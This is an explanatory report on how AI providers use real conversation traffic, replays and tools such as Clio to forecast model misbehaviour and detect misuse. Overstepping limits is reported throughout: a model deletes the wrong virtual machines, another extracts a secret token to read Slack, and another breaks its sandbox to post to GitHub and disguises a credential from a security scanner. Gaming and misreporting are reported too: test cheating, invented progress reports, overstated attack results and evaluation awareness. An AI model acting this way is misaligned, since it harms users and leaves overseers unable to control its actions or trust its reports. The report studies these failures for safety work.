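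The gap between replays and original sessions was wider for a newer model doing a different kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring only if a model's awareness of a replay appears in its written reasoning.

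### Agents and their tools

Sessions like the payroll developer's are much harder to replay than chats. The agent's next step depends on what the database returns, and the database has changed since the session. The provider can't simply connect an unreleased model to the live database, because the model could corrupt the payroll, which is the kind of harm the provider wants to forecast.

OpenAI addresses this by having a second language model produce the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the second model the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the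 real ending to a session from a pair in which the other was simulated. When the second model lacked the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the second model had all of it, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

OpenAI reached that figure after eight rounds of tuning both the simulator and the judge. In later work, GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge mistook simulated endings for real ones about 42% of the time, so it could tell them apart slightly more often than the earlier judge.

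The GPT-5.6 system card reports the clearest successful forecast for agents. Before release, replayed sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's term for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then monitored its employees' real use of the model and found an increase of similar size. In one case, an employee authorised deleting three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. However, the forecast was not entirely independent of employees' use, because some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using a near-final version of the model.

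Ordinary testing also revealed signs of trouble, without using anyone's conversations. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. A tendency to ignore restrictions in pursuit of a goal shows up when a task is hard enough, whether or not the task came from a real user.

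OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although flags for searching out credentials were more common with Astra. Astra also sometimes used access that nobody had given it. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about internal use, since its engineers work differently from its customers.

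### Learning from users' reactions

A replay discards the user's next message, which is often the best sign that something has gone wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a separate OpenAI method that starts from users' reactions. Language models searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, checked whether something ChatGPT had done might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

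In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote a macro that deleted whole rows. A grader reading only that reply would have seen a working macro. The failure became obvious when the user came back and said all their data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

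The search also found a possible romance scam, largely by chance. The user wanted help with increasingly desperate messages asking someone for money, and the model searching the logs wrongly attributed the desperation in them to the user.

Worsening mood is only a rough guide. If 2% of ordinary conversations contained a breach, about 4% of the flagged ones would, and the rest would be false leads. People get upset for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Flattery and convincing falsehoods may leave them content, although Sheahan reports that the search found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. Sheahan also found that GPT-5 detected more of the real problems than OpenAI's older o1 and o3 models, with fewer false alarms, and that its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

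Unlike replay, this search can begin only after people have used the model, so some of them will already have lost their data. But a failure found this way can become a test for the next model.

### The long-running model

OpenAI went through that whole cycle in 2026 with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when some OpenAI employees began to use the model.

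In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results publicly. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

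OpenAI's existing safety evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can stop them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

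Replaying older traffic might well have missed these failures too. The GitHub incident depended on a real weakness in the sandbox, which the model found only after an hour of trying. A language model simulating the sandbox would have had to make up that weakness, unless its training data or prompt already described it.

The incident is a strong reason to monitor a model in use before many people have it, but a weaker reason to keep customers' conversations, because OpenAI learned all of this from its own staff. The GitHub incident even happened during an internal evaluation, though that evaluation was designed to measure the model's research ability rather than its safety.

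### Failures too rare to sample

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. A provider would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and its graders would then have to recognise it. Yet on a service with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily.

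Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose all the failures of this kind occur in the 1% of conversations that mention certain chemicals. If the rate within that group is one in 100,000, a sample of a million from it would contain about ten failures. The provider can then divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all traffic. This works only if someone knows roughly which conversations are risky, which a red team also needs to know. It also fails if a new model can do something that no old conversation would prompt it to do.

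### Excluded traffic, grader errors and self-assessment

The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and much else, and both the forecasts and the checks on them used only the remaining traffic. A good score therefore shows that OpenAI can predict behaviour in that part of its traffic, but not how often GPT-5.4 misreads an uploaded contract, for example. The coding-agent experiments cover some of what was left out, but they used OpenAI's employees in place of its customers.

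Grader errors are harder to see because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release. Suppose that in every 100,000 replies, a behaviour occurs in 5 and the grader wrongly flags 10 others. The measured rate would be about 15 per 100,000, two-thirds of it false. A forecast of 15 would look perfect. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise by only a third. OpenAI says it validated its graders for earlier system cards, but acknowledges that the one for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

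For misaligned behaviour, the graders also rely on the chain of thought. OpenAI defines "fabricates facts", for example, as presenting something as true after indicating in the reasoning that it isn't. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so flags may have fallen partly because the model reveals less. However, many severe actions, such as deleting someone's data, are visible without any reasoning. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor that sees only actions can catch highly destructive ones, but can have difficulty telling subtle sabotage from an honest mistake.

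OpenAI also chose the categories, wrote the graders, used its own models to run them and decided what to publish. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that an OpenAI model comparing several companies' models may favour OpenAI's other models. They repeated their comparison with a different judge and got nearly the same ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model.

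In OpenAI's favour, Williams and colleagues disclosed problems with their study, most of which a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left out. They registered their hypotheses in public and reported that the main one had failed. After seeing the results, they also found and corrected two mistakes in their figures, both of which had favoured simulation. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After the corrections, simulation's overall advantage over Challenging Prompts was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and they do not treat it as confirmed.

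Outsiders still can't repeat the study on the original conversations, though Williams and colleagues also ran the method on WildChat, a public dataset, where its errors were larger. A similar forecast and check by another developer would help show whether the results hold beyond ChatGPT. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to a limited set of partners, provides a different sort of evidence. Its section on users' experiences is largely qualitative, so it can reveal kinds of failure but not how often they occur.

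### What would settle how much traffic adds

The OpenAI study cannot show how much better a provider does with traffic than without it, because all three methods it compared use traffic. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI knows the previous model's failure rates only because it graded that model's replies.

A fairer comparison would have two teams forecast a model's failures before its release, one using only written tests and red-teaming and the other also using replayed traffic. Each team would give an outside body its list of expected failures and their rates. After the release, human reviewers who did not know which team had made which predictions would check a sample of real conversations and count the serious failures each team had missed. The sample would need to include businesses and coding agents whose owners had agreed to take part.

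The comparison would need to cover several releases, and preferably several companies, because new kinds of failure are uncommon. OpenAI found only one in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, across four models. Providers would have a strong safety reason to examine conversations if the team with traffic kept finding serious failures that the other team missed, but a much weaker one if it mostly produced better estimates for failures that both teams already knew about.

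The second team could also repeat its work with 10,000, 100,000 and a million conversations. If 10,000 turned up nearly everything that a million did, a provider could get most of the benefit from a small number of volunteers.

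## What traffic shows about misuse and harm to users

Organised misuse may be spread over hundreds of accounts that each look ordinary, whereas the evidence that a model lied about using a tool is usually in one conversation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Investigators therefore spend much of their time looking for that context.

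### From one flag to a pattern

Many investigations start with a classifier, an automated filter that scores conversations for a kind of forbidden content. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus to spread more easily and resist immunity, which could help vaccine designers but could also make the virus more dangerous. The research was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated further. They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

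Investigators link one account to others by looking for shared internet addresses, servers, payment methods, working hours and wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts that sent traffic in identical patterns, at coordinated times, with shared payment methods. Anthropic concluded that one organisation was spreading its requests across them.

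Any one of these signals is weak. Colleagues share an office network, students copy the same prompt from a course handout, and most people in Lyon go to lunch at about the same time. Several signals together are much stronger evidence, but their strength depends on how many accounts the investigator compares. Suppose each of three signals matches by chance in one of every 100 pairs of unrelated accounts, and the signals are independent. All three will then match in one pair in a million. An investigator who compares a single flagged account with a million others should expect about one innocent match. A program that compares all million accounts with each other checks about 500 billion pairs, and about 500,000 of them will match by chance.

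In real traffic, the signals used to link accounts are also not independent. Employees of the same firm share a network, a company card and office hours, so their accounts can match on all three without any wrongdoing. Because of this, someone still has to check what the accounts were doing.

### A spying campaign in Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that was using its coding agent, Claude Code. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

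The individual tasks looked like legitimate technical work, but at its peak the operation made several requests per second, too fast for a human operator to have typed them. Far more text went into Claude than came out, which suggested that Claude was reading through stolen data instead of writing explanations for a person. Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work.

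That estimate leaves out work that never passed through Claude. The operators had built software to give Claude its tasks and track the results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude spent 18 hours on each of the 30 targets, the operators spent two hours on each, and the operators also spent 200 hours building the software. Claude would have done 90% of the work on the targets but 68% of the work overall (540 hours out of 800).

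In the logs, Claude also frequently overstated its findings to the attackers, for instance by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. A transcript of an attack is therefore an unreliable record of what the attackers obtained, and investigators need to check it against the victims' systems.

Part of the evidence for Chinese involvement was timing. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to be idle on a Chinese holiday. Anyone could fake this schedule to look Chinese, but Klein also cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, along with evidence he would not disclose.

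Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. Investigators of a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic's report included none, and Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that other possible victims therefore couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside knew how often humans had to step in or how reliable Claude's work had been.

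### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to do it with Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

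Only the pattern across many exchanges revealed the purpose. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-supported insights, which thousands of honest users might also write. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

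Anthropic relied heavily on metadata to identify who ran the campaigns. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own services.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. In June, Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The two periods only partly overlap, so the campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to it later.

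Some of the people in this traffic had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One request came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose session contained internal code and working passwords from several firms. Anthropic's fraud investigators therefore obtained confidential information from people whom Moonshot had apparently deceived.

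Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the harvested answers to train three versions of its Qwen model. Claude's traffic could provide some evidence of this, because Alibaba was also using Claude to build its model-training systems. The traffic can't show how much the answers improved Qwen. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, which only Alibaba can do.

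Outside support for the accusations is substantial but hard to weigh. OpenAI also reported attempts by more than 15,000 accounts to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). CyberScoop reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of systematic distillation. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but if they relied mainly on the AI companies' logs, their advisory is not independent evidence.

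China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Some independent experts were also unconvinced by the early US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) reported in July in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Anthropic has since published counts and descriptions of its methods, but outsiders still cannot examine the underlying logs.

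### Dating apps staffed by Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake dating profiles. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 Claude personas on over 20 apps sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The apps told users that everyone on them was human. To make this believable, the studio paid real people to take video calls and follow users on social media.

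The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says it could not see the deception or the payment scheme in any single exchange. However, the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and documents written for its developers described features meant to hide the scheme from app stores.

This case was both a misuse and a failure. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, but it stayed in character anyway. In some of these exchanges, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

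Claude's traffic couldn't show how much money people lost, because they paid through app stores or other companies' payment systems. It also couldn't show how they felt if they found out. Unlike in the espionage case, Anthropic published the names of several apps and web addresses that the studio controlled, so journalists, app stores and users can check them.

### Cases that left traces elsewhere

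Outsiders can more easily confirm a case when it leaves evidence outside the provider's logs. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking hacker who targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, partly through hotel Wi-Fi systems. Two months earlier, Microsoft's security researchers had published a report on the same hotel attacks. They presumably worked from affected devices and networks, so their report is fairly strong evidence that the attacks happened, but weaker evidence of how much of the work Claude did.

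Influence campaigns are meant to be seen by the public. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces six posts on X, each from a different account, whose text OpenAI had matched to comments generated by one ChatGPT user. Anyone can check that such posts exist, but only OpenAI can confirm that ChatGPT wrote them. In another case, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the banned accounts promoted a think tank and that some of the researchers linked to it said their affiliation was false. Their statements confirm part of the deception without the need for chat logs.

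Public evidence can also show that a chatbot played only a small part in an operation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Someone who read only the ChatGPT logs could have badly misjudged how much the operation relied on ChatGPT.

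### What Clio found in 2024

These investigations mostly followed suspicious activity back to its source. Clio let Anthropic find activity that nobody had flagged, because it groups conversations by subject without starting from a list of known abuses. Besides the search-engine spam network, Anthropic used it to find a large group of accounts all using the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic would not normally ban an account for one such conversation, but it removed these because they were acting together. It also found accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these networks varied their text enough to evade a simple search for repeated phrases, but Clio still grouped their requests because they had similar meanings.

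Anthropic also ran Clio when it did not know what to expect. Before the 2024 US elections, it used Clio to examine conversations about politics and voting. Most of the groups of conversations were harmless, such as people asking how the political system worked. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was also fairly mundane, such as requests for campaign material, which its rules banned. Findings like these are useful because a provider benefits from knowing that its fears were mostly unfounded.

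The most informative exercise was a check on Anthropic's existing classifiers. A Claude model gave each conversation in a random sample a "concern score" from 1 to 5. Anthropic then grouped the conversations and compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which is broad agreement, but each measure accounts for only about half of the variation between groups in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

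The disagreements fell into recognisable types:

| Conversations | What the existing classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Advice on the user's own CV | Often wrongly flagged, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details |
| Programming questions about security or networks | Wrongly flagged in several groups |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | Often wrongly flagged as harmful |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
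| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% |
| Unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% |

Anthropic treated the concern score as the correct answer, but a language model assigned that score and could have been wrong. A 31% flag rate therefore doesn't mean the classifiers missed 69% of violations, since some of the role-play may have been acceptable. Claude may also have refused some of the requests the classifiers missed. But the table still gives a provider a good list of places to look for classifier errors. Job seekers and security engineers are unlikely to report that a filter wrongly flagged them, because they may never find out.

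When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum group sizes that normally protect users' privacy, and a small number of authorised staff can link results back to accounts. But Clio detects patterns across many conversations, and Anthropic says it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse."

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Finding a single extreme case is a task for a classifier, but when such cases are rare, even a very good classifier can flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are seriously harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be very good performance. On average, it will catch 9.9 of the 10 harmful conversations and flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. About 99 in 100 of the flagged conversations a reviewer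 opens will therefore be harmless.

The classifier isn't at fault. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than there are real cases. The same classifier looks much better when the harm is more common:

| Harmful conversations per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
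| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the first row would mean 100,000 false alarms daily. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours of work a day, and strangers would read 100,000 innocent conversations.

Providers can reduce false flags by checking conversations in stages. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads the 1,010 flagged conversations, keeps 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest. About 10 harmful and 10 harmless conversations remain, so half of the flags are now correct. This only works if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both tend to flag Dungeons & Dragons players for discussing a paladin's damage per hit, the second check will remove few of those conversations.

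Looking at accounts also helps, but it creates a problem for heavy users. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who has 100 innocent conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5%, so a provider could wait for a second flag before acting. But this assumes that false alarms occur at random. A security engineer who asks about network attacks all day will trigger them much more often than a novelist or an accountant, and will look like a repeat offender. Waiting is also a bad policy when the first flag might be about a biological weapon.

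### Users in distress

Conversations can also contain signs of harm when nobody is misusing the model. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

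OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed signs of psychosis or mania. The message rate for suicide counts both explicit and implicit signs, while the user rate counts only explicit ones, so the two aren't quite comparable.

OpenAI acknowledged that the estimates are rough, because such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. False alarms could also inflate them. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of all users, two-thirds of the 0.15% it counted would be mistakes. Those mistakes could easily include a novelist writing a suicidal character or a worried parent asking about a son. The detector will also miss people who are in danger but never mention it.

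Researchers can't convert the weekly figure of 0.15% into a yearly one without following users over time. The share of users affected in a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people appeared every week, to 7.8%, if different people appeared each week.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should handle these conversations. When clinicians judged whether replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were judging the replies rather than the state of the users, but their disagreement suggests that a classifier often has no single correct label to learn.

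None of this shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people in a crisis look for someone to talk to and a chatbot is available at any hour. OpenAI's estimate that its updated model gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in these conversations is more direct evidence of the model's contribution, though OpenAI decided which replies counted as satisfactory. To find out whether a chatbot worsens or relieves symptoms, researchers would need to follow similar people who use it to different degrees, preferably after randomly assigning some to use it less.

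### Weakened judgement

People may also be harmed in a subtler way, by letting AI do too much of their thinking. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model graded each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values.

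Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. If Claude agrees without knowing much about the partner, she may form a false belief. If it tells her that self-respect matters more than loyalty, it may replace her priorities with its own. If it writes a break-up message and she sends it unchanged, she may regret sending it.

About one conversation in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 in the sample) carried a severe risk of false belief, about one in 2,100 (roughly 710) a severe risk of distorted value judgement, and about one in 6,000 (roughly 250) a severe risk of distorted action. Milder forms appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Rates were highest when people discussed personal subjects such as relationships.

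Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on distorted judgements or advice, and some of these users said they regretted sending messages that Claude had written. But users who seemed to have acted on a false belief still rated the conversations well. Training a model to please users might therefore make these risks worse.

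The labels are open to serious objections. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, mostly without evidence that any harm followed. A model cannot easily tell from one conversation whether a value judgement is "inauthentic", because it doesn't know what the user believed before. Someone who asks for a finished break-up message may have thought about the break-up for months and need help only because they write badly. The team checked the grader against human labels, but the human labellers read the same limited transcripts. At a reported rate of one conversation in 6,000, a false alarm rate of 0.01% would account for more than half of the cases.

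The study also found that the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That comparison used conversations that users chose to rate, so the rise could be due to changes in Claude, in its users or in which users submit ratings. Interviewing users some weeks later, including some whose conversations the grader labelled harmless, would test the labels much better than comparing them with another model's labels.

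### What happens outside the log

Conversation logs don't record what users do after the conversation, and users' intent can be hard to infer because the same request can serve work on a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic could see Claude help a scientist draft a research proposal on a dangerous virus, but not whether the laboratory ran the experiment or what the scientist intended. It withheld the names of the researchers in its five biology cases because they are working scientists and it does not claim that they meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

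According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and attackers sometimes use different AI models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. Each provider saw only its own part of the operation until Anthropic shared what it had found.

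In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2025) predicted that attackers would be running models on their own computers by 2026, so "we won't have this kind of visibility." He was at least partly wrong, since state hackers were still using Claude in 2026. But the attackers who have moved to private models may be the most careful, in which case threat reports would increasingly describe the less careful ones.

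### How much misuse do providers catch?

Threat reports count the misuse that companies detect. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this number means little unless we know how many similar accounts it missed.

The most direct check would be to have independent reviewers look for misuse in a random sample of conversations, flagged or not. But serious misuse is, again, rare. At 10 harmful conversations per million, reviewers would have to read a million to find 10. If the provider's systems had caught nine of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 56% to nearly 100%. With 10 million conversations and 90 of 100 harmful ones caught, the range would narrow to about 82–95%. Only an automated system could read that many conversations, and it might miss the same misuse as the provider's classifiers.

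A cheaper way to measure how much misuse a provider catches would be to plant some. An outside team could open ordinary accounts, imitate fraudsters or hackers against targets that had agreed to take part, and record how many of the accounts the provider found and how quickly. If it found 150 out of 200, its catch rate for that kind of misuse would be about 75%. The staff who monitor traffic must not know about the exercise, or they will look harder than usual. The result would still depend on how well the testers imitate real criminals, especially those whose methods nobody has discovered yet.

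Investigators could also start from crimes that came to light in other ways, such as through victims, police searches of suspects' computers or chat records left on unsecured servers. Suppose 50 fraudsters identified this way had used a particular chatbot, and the provider had already banned 20 of them. That suggests the provider catches about 40% of the fraudsters who use it. If it had banned 80 in total, there would be about 200 fraudsters among its users, including those already banned. The real catch rate is probably lower and the total higher, because fraudsters who are careless enough for the police to find are also easier for the provider to find.

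## How usage patterns are counted without anyone reading the conversations

A provider can't have its staff read a million conversations, and its users would object if it tried. Anthropic and OpenAI instead have language models read the conversations and give researchers only the totals. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and then names the groups. OpenAI's researchers first write a list of categories and then have a model sort messages into them.

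### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose Priya, who manages a dental practice in Hull, asks Claude to help her write to the receptionist, Tom, whose sick leave is about to run out. Claude drafts a kind letter but misstates how long statutory sick pay lasts. At the end, Priya mentions that she has hardly slept since her own diagnosis and asks whether she could take time off too.

If a random sample includes this conversation, a model first answers one or more questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. The main facet might be "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, answered in at most two English sentences and was instructed to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. Its answer here might be that the user wants a letter to an employee about the end of their sick leave. That would leave out the names Priya,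 Tom and Hull, as well as the diagnosis, which wasn't part of the main request. An ordinary program can work out simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

A second model turns the answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings get similar coordinates, so Priya's letter is close to an email about a colleague's lateness and far from a request to fix a Python error.

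Clio then groups the points with a standard method called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the points. To minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, it assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Every conversation is put in a group, even if it resembles no other. Anthropic uses up to many thousands of groups but keeps the exact number secret, because spammers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

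Clio discards any group, or cluster, with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person who wrote 500 letters about sick leave could not form a cluster alone. For each remaining cluster, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) reads 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers from outside it. The outside answers help the model choose a name that distinguishes the cluster, such as "Write letters to employees about absence and leave" instead of "Help with work emails".

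Finally, a model scores each name and description for privacy. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person or a small group, 2 a particular organisation, 3 that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 that it contains nothing identifying. A cluster called "Write letters for a dental practice in Hull" would probably score 2, and Clio would remove it. The scale measures whether readers could identify someone, not how sensitive the subject is, so a cluster about suicidal thoughts can score 5.

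The analyst sees the cluster's name, a two-sentence description and a count of, say, 1,900 conversations. Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so this one might sit under "Assist with workplace communication". The analyst can colour a map of the clusters by language or length, but can't open Priya's conversation. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost $48.81.

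Much of the information that matters for safety has been lost by this point. The analyst can't tell that Claude was wrong about sick pay or that a tired and ill person was asking for help. A facet such as "Did the assistant give incorrect information?" might have revealed the mistake, but only if the model answering it knew the correct figure. Side topics are often lost too, because Clio puts each conversation in a single cluster. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on its chat site cover several topics.

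### The 2024 accuracy tests

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees get no access to the raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Checking whether the summaries were accurate did require reading some conversations, so Anthropic's staff compared 200 of them with their summaries. Half were random and half had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. Staff also checked whether conversations belonged in their clusters, and ran Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew.

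| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary match the conversation? | 100 random conversations | 93% accurate |
| The same | 100 flagged conversations | 98% accurate |
| Does the conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 97% did |
| Does Clio recover known topics? | 19,476 artificial conversations on ordinary topics | 94% accurate |
| The same | 19,488 artificial conversations on harmful topics | 84% accurate |

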